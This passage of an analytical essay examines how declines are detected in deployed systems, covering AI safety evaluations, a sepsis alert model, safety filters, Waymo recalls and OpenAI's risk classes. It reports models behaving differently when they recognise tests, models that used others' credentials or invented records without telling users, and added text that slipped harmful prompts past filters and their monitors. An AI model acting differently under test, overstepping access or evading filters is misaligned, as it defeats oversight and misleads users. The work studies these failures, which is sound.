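Other evidence supports this. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about these matters as capability training continued. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 recognized it was being tested 22% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for earlier GPT models.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

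The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was an attacker's trick they should resist. Models that guess correctly might be better at the task anyway, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and the tests only approximately match the real cases, but the experiment makes it likely that a model's belief about the test's purpose affects its success.

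Recognition can therefore move a safety score either way while behaviour in real use stays the same. It can also keep the score steady while behaviour gets worse. Let a be the share of prompts that a model recognises as tests, s₁ its pass rate on those, and s₀ its pass rate on the others:

score = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀

Suppose the old version recognises 20% of the prompts as tests and passes 98% of those and 90% of the rest, for a score of 91.6%. The new version recognises 60% and passes 98% of those but only 82% of the rest, so its score is also 91.6% (invented numbers, author's arithmetic). A non-inferiority test would correctly show no decline in the score, but the new version would fail almost twice as often as the old one on prompts it does not recognise as tests.

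GPT-6.2 Astra appears to fit this pattern, since it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of recognising them. thezvi concludes that a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the scores alone don't show it, because Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse when they misread a test. Readers could interpret a steady score only if OpenAI published how often each version recognised the test and what purpose it inferred. Even that would be incomplete, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

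Replaying conversations reduces the risk that a model recognises a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in live use. But when a conversation involves software tools, the developer has to simulate the tools' replies, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal the test. OpenAI has started to track the differences between tests and real use directly, and it also uses automated auditors to search for faults. According to Infobae, these auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or invented records without telling the user.

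Some faults appear only when people use a model for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed and that staff noticed during limited internal use. OpenAI didn't need a significant difference in a pass rate to pause access, and it built tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

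Outsiders may soon learn more about how good OpenAI's tests are. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week agreement under which staff from Transluce, an evaluation group, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). The most useful results to publish would be the number of prompts behind each score, the grader's error rates and the share of prompts that each model recognised.

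## Medical AI and safety filters whose inputs change

The declines reported in OpenAI's system cards came with new versions of a model, but a system can also get worse without being altered if its inputs change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital switched off an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from an Epic Systems model that many US hospitals used. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not have helped, because the change was in the patients.

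### The sepsis alert

The first sign of trouble was a complaint from nurses that the sepsis model was raising too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the model three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. Its chair co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter which explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so many alerts were spurious.

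Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%.

With thousands of patients a day, chance can't explain that rise. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and a count of alerts is a poor substitute for it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which sent the healthier patients home. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14% with no new alerts at all. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, some of which may have been correct, since more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the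 first wave needed intensive care or died. (The 14% and the figures in the next paragraph are the author's arithmetic.)

Let q be the share of patients who have sepsis, s the share of those whom the model flags, and f the share of other patients whom it flags wrongly. Then

alert rate = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose a model flags 60% of true cases (s) and 5% of other cases (f), and 7.3% of its inputs are true cases (q). Its alert rate is then 9%. The rate rises to 21% if q rises to 29% and the model stays as accurate as before. It also rises to 21% if q stays the same and f rises to 18%, which would mean the model has become much worse. We can't tell from the number of alerts alone which of these changes has happened.

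The committee was still right to pause the alerts. Nurses had to respond to each one when they had the least time, and Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. The hospital routines that an alert triggers were mostly designed for bacterial sepsis. Earlier research had not shown that such warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital probably lost little by pausing this one. Under the cost rule for rollbacks, a modest probability that the alerts had become misleading was enough to justify the pause.

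### Why labelled cases stay few

To measure the model's accuracy, the hospital would have needed a label for each patient recording whether they developed sepsis. These labels arrive late because doctors may need days of tests to settle a diagnosis, and reviewers often work from records after the patient has gone home.

Serious cases are also rare. If 2% of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, there are only 20 events from which to estimate sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags. If it flags 16 of them, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. The other 980 patients give a precise estimate of the false alarms (98 false alarms would mean a rate between 8% and 12%) but no information about missed cases. Even if the hospital knew that the sensitivity had been exactly 80%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would raise the alarm only if the model flagged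 12 or fewer of the 20. It would detect a fall to 60%, which doubles the missed cases, just 58% of the time. (The figures in this part are the author's arithmetic, except those taken from a named study.)

A real decline can be smaller than that. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Of every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 had sepsis, and the model missed one more of them than it would have at first. It also raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. No doctor would notice one extra missed case in 100 patients. If the model originally caught 80% of cases, a hospital would need about 300 sepsis cases from each period, or about 2,700 patients per period, for an 80% chance of confirming the decline.

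Treatment makes the labels even harder to interpret. An alert may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early, and if the patient then never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Suppose that 20 patients would develop sepsis without treatment and that the model flags 16 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If early treatment prevents half of those 16 cases, the hospital records 12 cases, of which the model had flagged eight, so the measured sensitivity is 67%. If the doctors get better at treating flagged patients and prevent 12 of the 16 cases, the measured sensitivity drops to 50%, and the hospital might withdraw the model even though it still flags the same patients.

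Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study from England in which predictions of heart disease became less accurate over decades, most likely because more people were taking statins.

Before a hospital introduces a model, it can avoid the problem by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from doctors. Once doctors act on the alerts, the only comparable data come from patients whose alerts are withheld, and few hospitals would withhold a warning they believed in. Reviewers can instead judge from the notes whether a flagged patient was becoming septic when treatment began, but that takes expert time and involves some guesswork.

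The definition of a case can also change, much as a grader can become stricter. Finlayson and colleagues describe how new US billing codes for sepsis led almost overnight to 2.8 times as many recorded cases of severe sepsis. A model that flagged the same patients as before would have appeared to miss far more cases.

### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. This system works badly for AI models that their makers keep improving, because each significant change could require a new application. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). This guidance updates the first final version, issued in December 2024.

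According to the FDA, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's methods, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A change that is not in the plan, or that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new application. The guidance is not binding.

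This arrangement sets in advance how good an updated version has to be, which OpenAI left open in its system cards. A company that has agreed on a criterion with the regulator can't relax it after a disappointing result. But the plan covers only changes that the company makes, so it would not have detected the problem in Michigan. It could have helped with the repair if Epic had listed retraining on new patients among its planned changes.

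Monitoring after approval is much less settled. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a presentation by Dolin and his co-authors at Arizona State University, cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring how AI devices perform in real use noted that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked companies and hospitals what triggers a closer evaluation and how they define degradation and respond to it. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The document said it was not proposing policy, and its questions suggest that the FDA was still looking for workable thresholds.

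### A fall from the baseline or a breach of the floor

Dolin and colleagues distinguish two tests that such a threshold could use. Performance deviation testing checks whether performance has fallen from the baseline, and specification threshold testing checks whether it has fallen below a fixed floor. For example, a drop in sensitivity from 82% to 79% is small but breaches a floor of 80%.

A floor is the natural choice when a company has promised a level of performance, or when a hospital has just installed a model and has no local baseline. Testing against the baseline can give an earlier warning, but the baseline may stop being a fair comparison when the patients change. If a new disease makes sepsis harder to recognise, both the model and the doctors will become less accurate. The hospital then needs to know whether its staff do better with the alert than without it, which neither test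 measures.

With few cases, the burden of proof matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose the sensitivity floor is 80% and there are 20 sepsis cases. If the company must prove that the model meets the floor, with the whole 95% interval above 80%, the model must flag all 20, because flagging 19 gives a lower limit of 76%. If the hospital must prove a breach, with the whole interval below 80%, the model must flag 12 or fewer. Any result from 13 to 19 proves neither (author's arithmetic), so a plan that specifies only the 80% floor leaves those results open to dispute.

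### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Inputs change all the time, and most changes are harmless. People would soon ignore an alarm that went off every flu season. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore counts a change as harmful only if it raises the model's error rate by more than a tolerance. In one of the paper's examples, one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of cases. A test for any change in the data would raise an alarm, but the model remains accurate because the two classes are easy to tell apart.

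Their method needs correct labels for some of the new cases, though these may arrive late or in batches. It works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on a labelled baseline sample and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
2. Add the tolerance, which gives the alarm line.
3. After each new label or batch, recalculate a lower confidence limit for the current error rate, using a sequential method that stays valid however often the team looks.
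4. Raise the alarm when the lower limit is above the line.

The team splits the accepted false-alarm rate between the two limits, usually equally. If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most that accepted rate, such as 5%. A team that has a fixed minimum, such as 80% accuracy, instead of a baseline can use the same method.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They fed it several kinds of distorted images in batches of 50. Only one distortion, shifting the digit within the image, consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. In a second experiment they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful. Someone judging the new inputs by eye could easily have worried about the wrong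 ones.

The caution built into both limits makes the method slow. In one simulation, 1,000 baseline cases put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a measured error rate of 10%, the same gap and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line is at 17.5%. If the true error rate rises to 25%, even the best possible sequential test needs about 210 labelled cases to raise the alarm, and if it rises to 20%, about 1,800. For missed sepsis at a 2% event rate, 210 cases means 10,500 patients. (These figures and those in the next paragraph are the author's arithmetic.)

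Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow the error rate to drift during monitoring, but the test then tracks the average error since monitoring began. After 2,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, a jump to 30% takes another 1,200 cases to raise that average to 17.5%. Starting a new test at every case solves this but gives a weaker guarantee, as with a CUSUM chart.

The labelled cases must also represent all the cases. If a hospital reviews only the patients who triggered an alert, it will never find the ones the model missed, and the measured error rate could look excellent while the model misses more and more patients. A small random sample of patients without alerts is more useful here than a large sample of patients with alerts.

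### Safety filters that watch their own scores

Safety filters are models that check what users send to an AI system and block dangerous requests. Their inputs change faster than those of a hospital's AI, partly because some users try to get past the filters. Labels rarely arrive in real time, so a filter's accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% without anyone noticing.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that needs no labels. The monitor compares a filter's most recent 100 or 200 risk scores with an earlier set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The study is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists 19 corrections to the previous one.

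Leong ran 800 simulated streams through four filters. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream, taking about 40 prompts on average with the shorter window. In 106 streams, however, it had either raised an alarm before the change or also raised one in a matching stream without a change, which leaves 694 valid detections (87%).

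Leong accepts that the experiment measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Those detections therefore don't show that the monitor can recognise a failing filter. A working filter should give higher scores to harmful prompts, so many of these alarms may have been about changes that Podkopaev and Ramdas would class as harmless.

Two further experiments show that a change in a filter's scores can be an unreliable sign of lost safety. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a more realistic mixture that included computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Missing a real loss of safety is more dangerous than a false alarm. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts with added text that could deceive one of the filters. The filter scored most of them as safe, so they looked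 like ordinary traffic, and its monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

The mixed traffic also revealed a fault that the false-alarm rate doesn't count. The filter had scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test. If they were as harmless as the experiment assumed, and a company's users started writing fiction, the filter would block most of their requests. That would be a serious loss of usefulness, even though no dangerous request got through.

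A slow change is harder to detect than a sudden one. In simulations, the monitor detected changed prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the traffic. A CUSUM chart reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. But Leong got contradictory false-alarm rates for the chart on mixed traffic, 6.6% in one run and 100% in another, so the chart isn't ready to replace the simpler monitor.

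### From 20 prompts to 49

A company can also use a general language model as a second filter by asking it to rate the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1. Leong tested whether added text that gets harmful prompts past one filter also lowers the ratings of 20 such models. Each model rated the same harmful prompts with and without the added text. The study compares two kinds of input, but the same statistics apply when comparing a system before and after a decline.

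With 20 prompts, the average change was 0.047, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.253. A model's score could have fallen by a quarter of the scale without a significant result, so the first test was no evidence that the models were robust. Leong therefore raised the number of prompts to 49 and used an equivalence test. Sixteen of the 20 models passed with a margin of 0.15, and 19 passed with a margin of 0.20.

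Leong chose the 0.15 margin because the models gave the harmful prompts an average rating of 0.78 and a prompt counts as flagged at 0.5 or above, so an average prompt would remain flagged after a drop of 0.15. This is a better justification than most margins get, but it works only for prompts near the average. Of the 980 pairs of a prompt and a model, 59 (6.0%) went from flagged to unflagged, most with drops larger than 0.3. For at least one model, as many as nine of the 49 prompts may have become unflagged.

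An equivalence test on averages can miss a loss of that size. Suppose a model used to flag 49 harmful prompts, and its rating drops by 0.5 on nine of them, putting all nine below the flagging threshold, and stays the same on the other 40. The average drop is 0.09, with an upper confidence limit of 0.14, so the model passes a test with a margin of 0.15. Yet it now lets through 18% of the 49 prompts, with an interval from 10% to 31% (author's arithmetic). A company should set the margin on the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, because that share determines what reaches the system behind it. Measuring the share precisely takes many more than 49 prompts.

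Harmful prompts alone are not enough either. In Leong's first screening, 12 of 31 models rated every prompt at about 1.0, which would have been a perfect result on a set of harmful prompts. Some of these models had returned empty answers, which Leong's software recorded as 1.0. They reason before they answer, and they had reached the 16-token limit before giving a rating. One model, o3, needed a limit of about 46 tokens to give a valid rating to half of the harmless prompts, and about 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with added text. With a limit between the two, a change in what users send could stop such a filter from working even if the filter itself stayed the same. Counting empty answers separately would reveal this immediately, without any labels.

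For other faults, someone has to read and label prompts. Leong's results suggest starting with those on which two filters disagree. A second filter that the added text had not targeted gave a clearly different score on 37 of the 49 prompts that got past the first. Comparing scores would miss the other 12, so it helps to label a random sample as well. People can label prompts within hours, whereas a hospital has to wait for the patient's outcome. But if 2% of the traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 prompts again contains only about 20 harmful ones.

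## Self-driving cars and failures too rare to count

Twenty sepsis cases are too few to measure precisely how many a model misses, but a self-driving fleet may have no cases at all of the failure that matters most, a fatal crash. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads, so even a large fleet can go a year without a fatal crash, both before and after an update that makes its cars more dangerous.

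### What zero failures prove

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A model that refuses all of 100 dangerous prompts may still fail on as many as 3% of such prompts. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row.

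Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did this calculation for cars at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company needs

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Proving more than that, such as a modest improvement on human drivers, takes billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of 2016 would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, and concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release.

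The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Cars that are twice as safe as human drivers have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a death within that distance is poor evidence that the cars are dangerous (author's arithmetic).

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes directly from the probability of no events. It also matters little for RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer would have about 44 deaths over that distance (author's arithmetic), enough to make the normal approximation tolerable.

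### How long a decline takes to show

Suppose a company knows its old rate of some event well and drives far enough to expect nine events at that rate. If it raises the alarm at 15 or more, the false-alarm rate is 4%. If the true rate has doubled, it expects 18 events and has a 79% chance of raising the alarm. Detecting a doubling with about 80% power therefore takes roughly the distance that used to produce nine events, whatever the event is. If the baseline comes from a period no longer than the new one, the distance roughly doubles. (The figures in this part are the author's arithmetic.)

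At the rate for human drivers, nine deaths would be expected in about 830 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace the test would take eight years, and by the end the worse software would have been involved in about 18 deaths instead of nine.

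New kinds of failure are easier to detect. If the old software would be expected to produce fewer than about 0.35 failures of some kind over the same distance, two such failures are significant at the 5% level. But almost any incident looks unprecedented if it is described narrowly enough afterwards, so the company should define its categories beforehand.

### Do the earlier miles still count?

Companies update their driving software every few months or more often, so the miles driven with earlier versions may not be evidence about the current one. Waymo's update of 20 August 2025 is a good reason for this doubt.

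According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no trouble around school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and they drove on. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, but the fault did not appear in those miles because it came from combining the old feature with the new prediction method.

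A company that counts only the miles driven since its latest release can prove almost nothing about that release's death rate. Most of Waymo's fleet ran the August release for about two months, or some 16 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. Ignoring the earlier record also wastes good evidence, because most of the software and all the sensors stay the same from one release to the next.

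A compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. With no deaths in either period,

upper limit ≈ 3 / (new miles + w × old miles)

The table assumes 16 million new miles and 200 million old ones (author's arithmetic).

| Weight of an old mile (w) | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 19 |

Insurers face the same problem, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies their usual solution, credibility weighting, to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. The result depends on w, the weight given to records from before the update, which can't be estimated from records without deaths. A company could estimate w from more frequent events, such as minor collisions, by checking how much previous updates changed their rate. The company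 should use a lower w for situations that the update was meant to change.

A company can pool miles from different software versions to show that its cars are safe enough. To detect a decline in safety, it has to analyze each version separately, because a good safety record over 200 million miles would hide a bad one over 16 million.

### Near misses and other substitutes

Waymo found the school-bus fault without waiting for a collision. On 22 September 2025, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

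Near misses, hard braking and traffic violations are useful because they are common. If a fleet has one near miss every 10,000 miles, nine of them take 90,000 miles, which is less than a day's driving for Waymo. They can stand in for crashes because

crash rate = rate of near misses × share of near misses that end in a crash

As long as the share stays constant, a doubling of near misses means a doubling of crashes.

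Counting a more common event, such as hard stops, in place of crashes fails when an update changes the share of those events that end in a crash. Suppose new software brakes later, which halves the number of hard stops but triples the share that end in a crash. Crashes would then rise by 50%, but anyone counting hard stops would conclude that the car had become much safer. A more cautious car may brake hard more often and hit fewer people. Developers can also tune the software to reduce the events they count, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the thumbs ratings it then used to judge the model.

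Some serious failures have no minor version that happens often enough to count. For example, counting near misses would not show what a car does after it hits someone, which was the question in the Cruise case.

### A suspension after one crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her 20 feet, as Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reports. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing. The DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it can suspend permits immediately when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set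 length.

One crash provides almost no information about a crash rate, especially when a human driver started it. The DMV still had reason to worry about what happened after the impact, because a single crash can expose a fault in the whole fleet. When a human driver makes a bad decision, other drivers may well do better in the same situation, but cars that run the same software would probably repeat the mistake.

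The second ground, KQED reports, was the DMV's accusation that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision. Cruise replied that it had shared the video proactively. If the DMV was right, the omission weakened all of Cruise's other evidence, because a regulator relies on companies to report their own failures. If a company reports only half its failures, a record of no reported failures in n miles limits the true rate to about 6/n instead of 3/n (author's arithmetic). Withholding evidence about one crash would therefore be a better reason for a general suspension than the crash alone.

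Opening an investigation is a much milder step than suspending a permit, so it requires less evidence. NHTSA opened one in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The agency had also begun its school-bus investigation after a single reported incident, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely had similar incidents before. The citations soon supported this.

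### Did Waymo's school-bus fix work?

Waymo believed its November 2025 software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the repair.

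The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it, because Waymo drove with the fault for about two months and with the repair for almost a year. If NHTSA's count covers the whole year, most incidents would fall after the repair even if the monthly rate had dropped by three quarters (author's arithmetic). The total would help to settle the question, but NHTSA is treating it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

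Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If so, it has gone about five months of school term without one, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.6 citations a month on the current rate, compared with about seven a month before the fix (author's arithmetic). That would be a large improvement if the cars still meet as many school buses and schools still record violations as carefully. Most likely, the first repair was incomplete and later changes helped, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can check this yet.

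### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars continued to have problems with freeway construction after the company first tried to fix them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then stopped freeway trips, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

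In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other states.

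Waymo filed its two newest recalls on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 4,488 vehicles and eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, with three more on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. Waymo was still working on the repair for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall followed one crash at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished the update for it.

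The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to fail together when they reach the same closure, just as a model that answers one dangerous request in a refusal test tends to answer reworded versions of it. The effective number of observations is therefore nearer three than 13. The June software clearly didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it reduced the failure rate without knowing the number of freeway miles and closures in each period.

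The DMV was right not to wait for a better estimate. A car that enters a construction zone at speed could kill several workers, and the ban didn't affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets, so the disruption was limited. Deciding when to lift the ban is harder. To show that its cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo needs them to handle about 300 different closures without an error, on test drives with a human at the wheel or in realistic simulations. In June, Waymo resumed freeway trips nine days after it began installing the fix, and it didn't state in its recall report how many closures the new software had passed.

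### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its recalls suggest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Waymo researchers. In 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance data for 25.3 million miles showed 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

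The uncertainty in such a percentage depends on the number of events behind it. A 92% reduction could mean two claims where 25 were expected, with a 95% interval from 71% to 99%, or 20 claims where 250 were expected, with an interval from 88% to 95% (author's arithmetic). The record is still too short to prove much about deaths. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09.

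These intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark. Many drivers never report minor crashes, so researchers must estimate how many are missing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a range of assumptions about which crashes would reach the police, for both driverless and human-driven cars. If the benchmark in the first study was 25% too high, the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes shrinks to 44%, while the 80% reduction in injury crashes shrinks only to 75% (author's arithmetic), so the injury finding is more robust. The choice of human drivers also matters. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Waymo with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who work on the same streets, instead of with the general population.

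To detect a decline in safety, Waymo's crash rate should also be compared with its own past rate, not with that of human drivers. If its rate of injury crashes doubled from 80% below the human rate to 60% below, the company could still truthfully advertise its cars as much safer than people. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. That is evidence against a general decline, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the freeway software, because none of the closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall involved a crash.

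## Reclassifying a frontier model

California barred Waymo from its freeways without changing the cars themselves. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, do something similar when they move a model to a different risk class. The class usually depends on what the model could help someone do, not on how often it fails, so a model moves up when it gets better at something dangerous. Its safeguards can get worse without affecting its class.

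### How developers assign a class

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and sets two levels for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management decides. The Decoder adds that if new data surfaces, "existing safety assessments can be re-evaluated", so they could change in either direction.

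Anthropic similarly ranks its models by how much they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached one of its thresholds. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

A model's class alone doesn't determine whether a developer may release it. OpenAI can release even a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for this judgment and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model, which the company had to do sixteen months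 later.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI assigned the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later with restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

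A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as hardened.

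Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the solutions might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also gave it a hardened browser and a hardened operating system as targets, and it built a working chain of attacks on each.

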